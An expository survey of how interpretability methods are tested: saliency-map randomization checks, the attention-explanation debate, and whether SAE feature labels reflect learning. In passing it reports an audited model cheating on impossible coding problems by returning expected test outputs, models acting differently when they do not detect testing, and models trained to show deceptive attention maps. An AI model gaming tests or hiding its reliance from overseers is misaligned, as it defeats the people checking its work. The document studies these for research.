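A picture can be useful and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined heatmaps like this, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a real example. An SAE feature separated text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Labelling the feature "AI-written text" would have been a mistake, even though it was good at the task.

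The same discovery was useful in a different way because it exposed a fault in the dataset. Smith and colleagues found a similar fault when a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, since only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They also note that researchers can use an SAE from one model to check data intended for another, so this kind of success is evidence about the data and needn't reveal anything about the model under study.

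Steering has a similar problem. The Google DeepMind team raises the possibility that the direction subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. The team doubts this happened, but the 8% figure would be the same either way.

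A simple baseline helps with some of these doubts by serving as a null model. In AxBench, counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best-chosen SAE features, without using the model's activations. The word counts may have picked up patterns specific to the language model that generated the passages. Either way, good detection on this test would be nearly as likely if a feature reflected only the words in the passage, so the likelihood ratio for any deeper claim about the model is close to 1. If a feature did far better than word counts, it would be much less plausible that the feature reflected only those words, though other explanations would remain.

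Losing to a baseline is harder to interpret. Prompting steered Gemma best, but Gemma had been trained to follow prompts, and prompting doesn't reveal how the model represents a concept. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed the right ones. The SAE may also have represented accidental patterns as neatly as real ones. The result shows that the linear probe detects harmful prompts better, but not which explanation is true.

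The baselines in these comparisons also start with an advantage, because someone has already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the mixed record. They think SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on a known concept but are especially good at finding unknown ones. The Google DeepMind team largely agrees. But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines at finding unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a plain probe could also have revealed the full stops, once they looked at which tokens in a large collection of text activated it most.

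A true explanation can also fail to help because its user doesn't know what to do with it. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have succeeded with the same features, so the score depends on both the picture and its user.

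Some explanations may have no use until much later. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that important breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should work this way, but thinks that too many already do. The team also counts modest uses, so an explanation can pass its test by helping a researcher predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. A true explanation of a model's behaviour should usually make such predictions possible, even if nobody has a practical use for it yet.

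## Does a heatmap change when the model does?

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change once that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing heatmaps from trained image classifiers with those from the same classifiers after their weights were randomized, and with those from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

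One of the paper's examples is a skeletal X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages. Guided backpropagation, a popular heatmap method, produced virtually the same picture for a network trained on the task and for one with random weights. Since the untrained network was about as likely to produce that picture as the trained one, the picture's likelihood ratio is close to 1 for any claim about what the trained network had learned.

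### Random weights and shuffled labels

The main test is cascading randomization. The researchers give the layer nearest the output random weights and make a new heatmap. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. With Inception v3, a later relative of the network with the curve detectors, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomize a single layer at a time and keep the learned weights in all the others, to see which layers the heatmap depends on.

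They measured the similarity between the old and new heatmaps in four ways. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by importance. One uses the signed scores, and the other uses their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth measure compares the directions of their edges. All four are near zero when one of the maps is pure noise.

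| Method | How it makes a heatmap | What happened with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the activations of a late layer, using gradients | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Works out the gradient but drops negative values at each step back through the network | The map stayed almost the same |
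| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map | The map stayed almost the same |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | The signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline, usually a black image, and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two | The signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed |

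Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. The result can depend on the measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two failing methods, so a researcher who used only SSIM would have rejected Grad-CAM too. For the last two methods in the table, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once, yet a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized.

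For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap method gives the same picture for this network and one trained on the correct labels, the picture cannot explain how images relate to their labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so the result looked plausible. Integrated gradients also preserved the digit's shape.

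The failing methods produce pictures much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single small filter. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the filter's neighbouring outputs are active. The pattern of active outputs is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random. Edges also tend to lie on the object in the photograph, so viewers may mistake them for the features the network used.

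### Two pixels and two models

A model with two pixels is enough to show how the methods differ. Let

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let the input be (2, 5). The edge detector here simply subtracts the first pixel from the second.

| Weights | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 1 | (3, −1) | (6, −5) | 3 |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.4) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

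Both models output 1. In the first model, the first pixel raises the output and the second pixel lowers it, and in the second model these roles are reversed. The gradient and gradient × input both show the reversal if the heatmap distinguishes positive from negative values, but the edge detector gives 3 whatever the weights are.

Gradient × input also carries the input into the picture. The second pixel is 2.5 times as large as the first, so multiplying by the input makes its score 2.5 times larger relative to the first pixel's under any weights. A black pixel has the value 0 and gets a score of 0 from every model. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same result as gradient × input for a linear model. (The derivation by Adebayo and colleagues ends with an extra factor of ½, which is a slip.)

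This isn't necessarily a fault, because the scores 6 and −5 add up to the output and so correctly divide the credit between the pixels. The gradient measures something different, the effect of a small change. But someone looking at a large heatmap cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the weights and how much from the photograph.

In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) used this point to defend integrated gradients, a method they helped invent, against an early version of the test. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. These pixels score zero for both the trained and the random network, which pushes the unsigned rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as they got by multiplying the digit by two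 unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They added that this does not make the method trustworthy, and that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input from integrated gradients. On Inception, the similarity between heatmaps before and after randomization dropped by almost half, and the maps soon looked random. On a version of BERT that classifies film reviews, integrated gradients changed after randomization both with and without the multiplication. This is probably because researchers add up the scores for all the numbers that represent a token, and the positive and negative scores cancel out.

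They conclude that results for images do not carry over to text. That may be right, but they used SSIM for images and a signed measure for text. The signed rank correlation was also near zero for images, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Their advice to make each heatmap with and without the multiplication and compare the two is sound.

### Failing for the wrong reason

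A heatmap can stay the same because the correct answer has stayed the same. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the researchers use for the test. To separate the two influences, they propose averaging over several tasks:

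Λ(x) = Σ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x),

where the sum runs over tasks t, S is the heatmap for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network.

They then designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. An edge detector would have produced the same heatmap for both networks, so guided backpropagation's heatmaps do sometimes depend on the model.

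Yona and Greenfeld's revised test is easier to pass than the original, since a method generally needs to respond on only one of the tasks. They see this as a problem with the whole approach and suspect that the requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad. They also judged their heatmaps by eye, from examples. But their experiments show that a method can fail on ordinary photographs, with one object in the middle, because of the photographs themselves.

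Randomization may also leave much of the model's behaviour unchanged. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that kept the first 12 layers of a classifier and randomized those above. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave it dark before and after randomization.

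Binder and colleagues also prove that strong activations tend to keep their influence under random weights. If two groups have the same number of activations, and every activation in one is at least ten times as strong as every activation in the other, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive effect on a neuron is at most about 3%. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When they randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly related to the original ones, so a faithful heatmap would not be expected to change much.

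The architecture can matter more than the heatmap method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three systems that find objects in photographs, and scored by hand how strongly the heatmaps responded to random weights. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. The score of 1 was partly due to a checkerboard pattern that random weights produced in the heatmaps. The pattern also raised the SSIM, even though the highlighted area had moved. These scores are based on 15 images, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method's result on one network holds for every network.

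### Passing for the wrong reason

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it is not sufficient, however. Suppose a faulty program swaps the two pixels' gradients in the small linear model, reporting (−1, 3) for the first set of weights and (0.4, −0.5) for the second. The heatmap passes because it depends entirely on the weights, but it always credits the wrong pixel.

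Noise passes even more easily. For two heatmap patches A and B, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Binder and colleagues point out that this favours gradient maps, which are often noisy in deep networks. A researcher who ranks methods by how much their maps change may therefore be ranking them by noise.

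Binder and colleagues found that this ranking differed greatly from the results of another test, in which they replaced the most highlighted patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Blurring has the same drawback as deleting a region, so this test isn't decisive either. They recommend using weight randomization only to check whether a heatmap responds at all, not to choose between methods that do.

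Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The smooth version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. The efficient version does not compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of each one, roughly how widely its scores are spread over different values, and computes

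q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, q is 0.5. A positive q means the heatmap became more disordered when the network did.

These changes altered the original ranking. Smoothing hurt gradient-based methods most, and in the efficient version guided backpropagation moved above the gradient. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included heatmaps of random numbers, which should rank last. These heatmaps usually ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image) or a form of LRP. The revised tests were generally more consistent than the original when the researchers disturbed the inputs and the models, but none scored close to perfect.

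The heatmaps from all ten methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the model's weights were randomized. All ten would therefore pass a test that required only some change. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much change is enough, and their results make it hard to see where to set one.

### How researchers use the test now

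Weight randomization has become a routine check in papers that introduce heatmap methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents passing as the main advantage of its method, a modified form of gradient × input that removes the outline of the object when the network is random. *SUNY* (2023) illustrates the cascading test with one photograph and reports a pass. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) includes the cascading, layer-by-layer and label tests.

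The label test takes more work because it requires training another network. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran it on a small set of marine debris images to avoid retraining a detector on a large dataset.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, still use weight randomization as a check on heatmaps, its traditional role. They built an image classifier that scores each class by adding up contributions from separate patches, and the heatmap displays those contributions. For their main comparisons, they insert or delete the highlighted patches and track the prediction. They also report that the heatmaps change when the weights are random, and take this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The check adds little here, because the heatmap's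 values sum to the class score and so must change whenever that score does.

Researchers therefore usually run a pass-or-fail check alongside another measure of quality. Hedström and colleagues have added their revised tests to Quantus, a public software library, so others can run them with little extra work.

### Attention heatmaps

An attention heatmap plots numbers taken directly from inside the model, so it would normally change if the weights did. NLP researchers therefore argued instead about whether the model's answer changes when the attention does.

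Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers hₜ for each word. The network combines these lists using attention weights αₜ that add up to 1,

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …,

and makes its prediction from h. In one scathing film review, the network attended strongly to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. Both heatmaps fit the prediction, but they suggest different reasons for it.

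Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlations between attention and gradients were weak, averaging about 0.1 to 0.5 across their datasets. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, they were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. One probable reason is that a recurrent network passes information along the sentence before it applies attention. Its representation of "was" may already contain information about "waste", so the brightest words in the heatmap may not be the ones that most affect the prediction.

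Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the altered heatmaps as evidence because the network never produced those weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention from the part of the model that computes it and searched for new weights separately for each review. A review has well over a hundred words and the model gives only one output, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same prediction. If every word's numbers already point to a negative review, for example, any set of weights gives a negative prediction.

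Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. Performance hardly changed on two news datasets, so they dropped those tasks, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. In one medical task, attention patterns varied considerably between these networks, which made the large differences in attention that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

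Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention differed less from the original than in Jain and Wallace's search. To test whether the new attention weights were as good as the original ones, they gave them to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

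| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped most in three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. In the anaemia task, the alternative weights helped just as much. The results refute the idea that learned attention is arbitrary, but they don't show that the brightest word caused a particular prediction, because a word can be generally useful for a task without affecting the network's answer in one review.

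Later attempts to train such networks had mixed results. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the method to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models with misleading attention maps that people found more believable. An attention heatmap is therefore weak evidence about any model whose makers had a reason to hide what it relies on.

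### A more decisive comparison

A random network is a poor standard for anything beyond a basic check because nobody knows what its correct heatmap looks like. Comparing two trained networks that must use different parts of the same image is more informative. Yona and Greenfeld came close to this design with images that contained a digit and sometimes another shape. One network had to identify the digit and the other the shape, and both were right 99% of the time. The gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the object relevant to the network's task. An edge detector would have given both networks the same map, and a map of noise would have highlighted neither object.

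A good comparison would also include changes to the network that should not change the heatmap. In many networks, researchers can double the weights and biases that feed a layer and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing the network's output for any image. If the heatmap changes anyway, the change reflects the particular values of the weights and biases rather than what the network computes.

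A digit and a shape are easy to tell apart, so success on such images shows only that a method can find the right object. Testing claims about particular pixels or words requires finer differences, which researchers can create by building a known dependence into a model. They would also have to repeat the comparison for each type of network. For example, in one of the detectors that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested, guided backpropagation was the same as the ordinary gradient, because the network had none of the units at which the method drops negative values.

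## Do feature dashboards show what the model has learned?

Researchers can compare heatmaps from a trained network and a randomized one pixel by pixel, because both are maps of the same image. They can't pair up feature dashboards this way, because an SAE trained on the randomized network learns its own dictionary, and its feature 500 is unrelated to feature 500 in the trained network's SAE. Researchers have therefore mostly compared the features' average quality, so their conclusions depend on how they measure quality.

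### How researchers label a feature and score the label

Researchers build a dashboard by running the model on a large body of text, recording how active each feature is on every token, and keeping the passages where it is most active. They find the tokens each feature promotes by calculating its direct effect on the model's output. A feature's strongest examples may not show a second meaning, so Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) also sampled passages where each feature was less active. They studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and their main dictionary had 4,096 features.

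Thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Bricken and colleagues checked their labels with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons.

1. Claude read 49 short examples with the feature's activation on each token, rounded to a scale from 0 to 9. The set included strong and weak activations, random text, and passages with the feature's usual tokens in other contexts.
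2. Claude wrote a brief explanation of when the feature is active.
3. In a new conversation, Claude received the explanation and 60 other examples, and predicted the activation on every token.
4. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. This was the auto-interpretability score.

Newer versions give the language model a simpler task. In "detection", it reads the label and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the language model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the label is poor, or that the language model made mistakes. A high score means that the label helps predict when the feature is active, which is evidence of an association between the two.

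### Labels that fit the examples but not other text

Even that claim may hold only for the kind of text the researchers used. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the sentences that most activate a neuron can share one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another.

A label can also be too broad without losing any points. Suppose a feature is active on only one in five passages about watermelons, and its label is "watermelon". The judge sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. All of the first 50 mention watermelons and probably none of the others do, so the judge gets everything right. Watermelon passages that leave the feature inactive hardly ever appear in the test. The score depends mainly on

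P(label fits | feature active),

while someone who reads the dashboard is likely to assume that

P(feature active | label fits)

is high as well.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the second probability, which they call sensitivity, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the feature. They left the feature's label out of the request because a vague label could lead to unsuitable passages and make a good feature score poorly.

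The researchers tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the passages were suitable, the researchers showed people 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with controls. People rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so the failures were probably due to the features rather than the passages.

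About 6% of the high-scoring features therefore had poor sensitivity. The rate for the whole dictionary could differ, because Tian and colleagues dropped nearly 80% of their initial 10,000 features. These were either too rare or often became inactive when the researchers shortened their examples. The researchers also found some features with high sensitivity and low auto-interpretability scores. Most of these looked meaningful on inspection, so the low scores were mainly noise.

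One known cause of poor sensitivity is that SAEs are trained to use few features at once. If a dictionary has features for both "maths" and "algebra", the SAE can use one fewer feature by leaving "maths" inactive whenever "algebra" is active. The "maths" dashboard would still show only mathematics, so it would not reveal that the feature misses algebra. Larger dictionaries, which have more of these specific features, had lower average sensitivity. Poor sensitivity matters most when someone wants to use a feature for detection, since the dashboard of a feature for harmful requests could show only harmful requests even if the feature misses most of them.

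### Features from random networks

A label with poor sensitivity is inaccurate, but the feature may still reflect something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether high scores depend on learning at all. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

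| Version | Weights in the layers | Embedding of each token | Fuzzing scores in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Above chance |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values | Overlap with the trained version |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Learned | Overlap with the trained version |
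| Fully randomized | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random | Overlap with the trained version |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time the token appears | Near chance |

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a version of Llama 3.1 70B write and test their labels. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions, though the randomized versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models.

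The fully randomized version scores about as well as the trained one, while the noise control scores near chance even though it has learned weights. In the high-scoring versions, a token starts with the same list of numbers every time it appears. The scores therefore seem to depend much more on this consistency than on what the layers have learned. The control isn't a perfect comparison, because a trained model never receives such noise in normal use and may process it strangely.

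A little algebra shows how structure in the text can survive random weights. Suppose a list of numbers x is a sum of a few patterns from a large set,

x = Dz,

where the columns of D are the patterns and z, which is mostly zeros, gives the amount of each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

z stays the same even though the patterns have changed. If z has an entry for the word "papers", that entry is nonzero on the same tokens as before, and an SAE could learn the new pattern that goes with it. Real networks also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications. But the SAEs in this study take the residual stream as input, and that stream starts with the token's embedding, which probably helps preserve the token's identity.

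Heap and colleagues consider a second explanation, that random networks create some of this structure. When they passed word embeddings or pure noise through a small untrained network, an SAE could describe the output more compactly than the input. They don't know which explanation matters more in the Pythia models.

### Counting the words behind a feature

Heap and colleagues printed sample dashboards for random networks. One feature in a fully randomized network is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but "the token Stark" would be a much simpler label. Another feature, from a network before training, responds to "trainers" whether the word means tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

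To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. A feature whose activation is divided equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or 2 bits.

The trained and randomized networks did differ in average entropy. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent ideas that many words can express. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

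Informative features combine high entropy with a high score, because one description then covers many different words. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had consistently high entropy and its features were nearly impossible to describe. Heap and colleagues found features with both high entropy and high scores in the trained version of their largest model. In its randomized versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

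Even so, entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A feature that responds to "big", "Big" and "BIG" has a higher entropy than one for "Stark" but is hardly more abstract. A label can also sound more abstract than its examples, even in a trained network. For example, one feature's label describes economic concepts, growth and progress, but all three of its printed examples contain the phrase "Economic Development".

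Forum members discussed an early version of the paper in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that single-token features explain the similar scores, because "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and test. Another was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. The entropy results support both commenters and confirm the paper's main point, that the average score does not show this difference in quality.

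### What people and automated scores found in one layer

An appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that features from a randomized one-layer transformer had a higher median auto-interpretability score than features from the trained one. But Heap and colleagues cite the paper as a study in which these scores distinguished the trained transformer from the random one. They attribute the difference from their own results to model size, because the gap in scores they found between small trained and random models narrowed in larger ones.

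Bricken and colleagues made their random network by shuffling the numbers within each of the trained network's weight matrices. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and were easy to predict. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find explanations for them that made much sense. Among features not tied to a single token, the trained network's scored higher than the random network's. The one-layer results are therefore closer to the Pythia results than Heap and colleagues suggest, and model size may not be needed to explain the difference.

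In the one-layer study, other measures showed a clear gap between the trained network and the random one. One of the researchers rated features without knowing where they came from, and the trained network's features scored higher. The scale rewarded a specific explanation and consistency with both the examples and the promoted tokens. In another test, Claude used a feature's label to judge whether the feature would promote a given token. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50% for the random one, which is the same as guessing.

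That second result is unsurprising, because random output weights promote random tokens, but it makes the promoted tokens a useful part of a dashboard. The SAE in this study was trained only on neuron activations, not on how the model used them afterwards. If a feature is active on Arabic text and also promotes Arabic tokens, the match cannot come from the text alone, because the model must have learned it in its output weights.

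### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Another kind of null model keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder contains the features' directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three such baselines.

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
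- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the pattern that each feature looks for is random and never changes. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen baseline, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The researchers compared these with ordinary SAEs on three standard tests besides reconstruction. The first was an auto-interpretability score, the share of 100 texts that a language model classified correctly from the feature's label. The second was sparse probing, in which they chose the single feature that best separated texts with and without some property, and used it to classify new texts. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. The third was causal editing. In one example, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place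 Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

The best baseline on each test scored close to the ordinary SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline was best on all three tests, as the scores for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B show.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
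|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline did as well as the ordinary SAE on every test. Across two language models and two types of SAE, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Even so, the frozen decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing on sparse probing. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

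Differences this small are also hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single scores have to differ by about 0.035 on this kind of sparse probing, and by 0.016 on auto-interpretability, before the difference is reliable. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 is too small to trust for sparse probing but large enough for auto-interpretability. These thresholds are only a rough guide here because they come from a different SAE and a somewhat different scoring procedure.

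### What a frozen autoencoder can still learn

The soft-frozen baseline sounds almost random, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. Each direction can be as far as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

from its start, where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Training can therefore give d a cosine of 0.6 with some real pattern in the activations, nearly 30 times what chance would typically give.

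*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but not a partial one that is good enough to be useful. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine similarity with the starting direction to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small, but the learned part can still be about 15 times the chance value.

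They chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seem to learn similarly at first. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end. If small adjustments to random directions are enough for good reconstruction, good reconstruction is poor evidence that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

The encoder matters more than the decoder for a dashboard because it determines which texts activate a feature. In the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen baselines, the encoder is still trained, so it isn't surprising that their features have clear top examples. The frozen-encoder baseline is a stricter comparison. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the average for the ordinary SAE was 0.90, so training the encoder clearly made a difference.

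All three baselines also receive activations from a trained language model, so even a random direction or a random selection of neurons can pick up something the model has learned. These experiments therefore test whether the SAE has found a special set of features. They can't show whether the information in those features comes from the model's training, which the experiments on random Pythia networks test.

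### Artefact, weak score or structure in the text

Two results suggest that the features are not just artefacts that an SAE would produce from almost any activations. In the noise control, the same kind of SAE found hardly any describable features. The match between labels and promoted tokens in the one-layer study would also be hard to explain if the features were artefacts. But the exact set of features depends on the SAE. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features reappeared when they trained the same SAE again from a different random start. Real structure can be divided up in several ways, so a feature may respond to something real without being one of the model's own units.

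Another conclusion is that the structure is in the text and passes through any network, trained or not. This explains single-token features well, and these are common even in trained models. But it doesn't explain features that respond to many different words with a shared meaning, which are typical of the later layers of trained networks.

The best-supported conclusion is that average scores are too weak to tell these cases apart. The Pythia experiments show this directly for auto-interpretability, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. Some tests deserve more trust than others. When Chanin used artificial data with known features, better SAEs generally did better on sparse probing. He couldn't check auto-interpretability this way because it requires real text.

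If a feature's examples all contain the same token, a high auto-interpretability score is about equally likely whether or not the feature is a product of training, so the score is little evidence that it is. The score should be stronger evidence if the examples use varied words and the tokens the feature promotes also fit the label.

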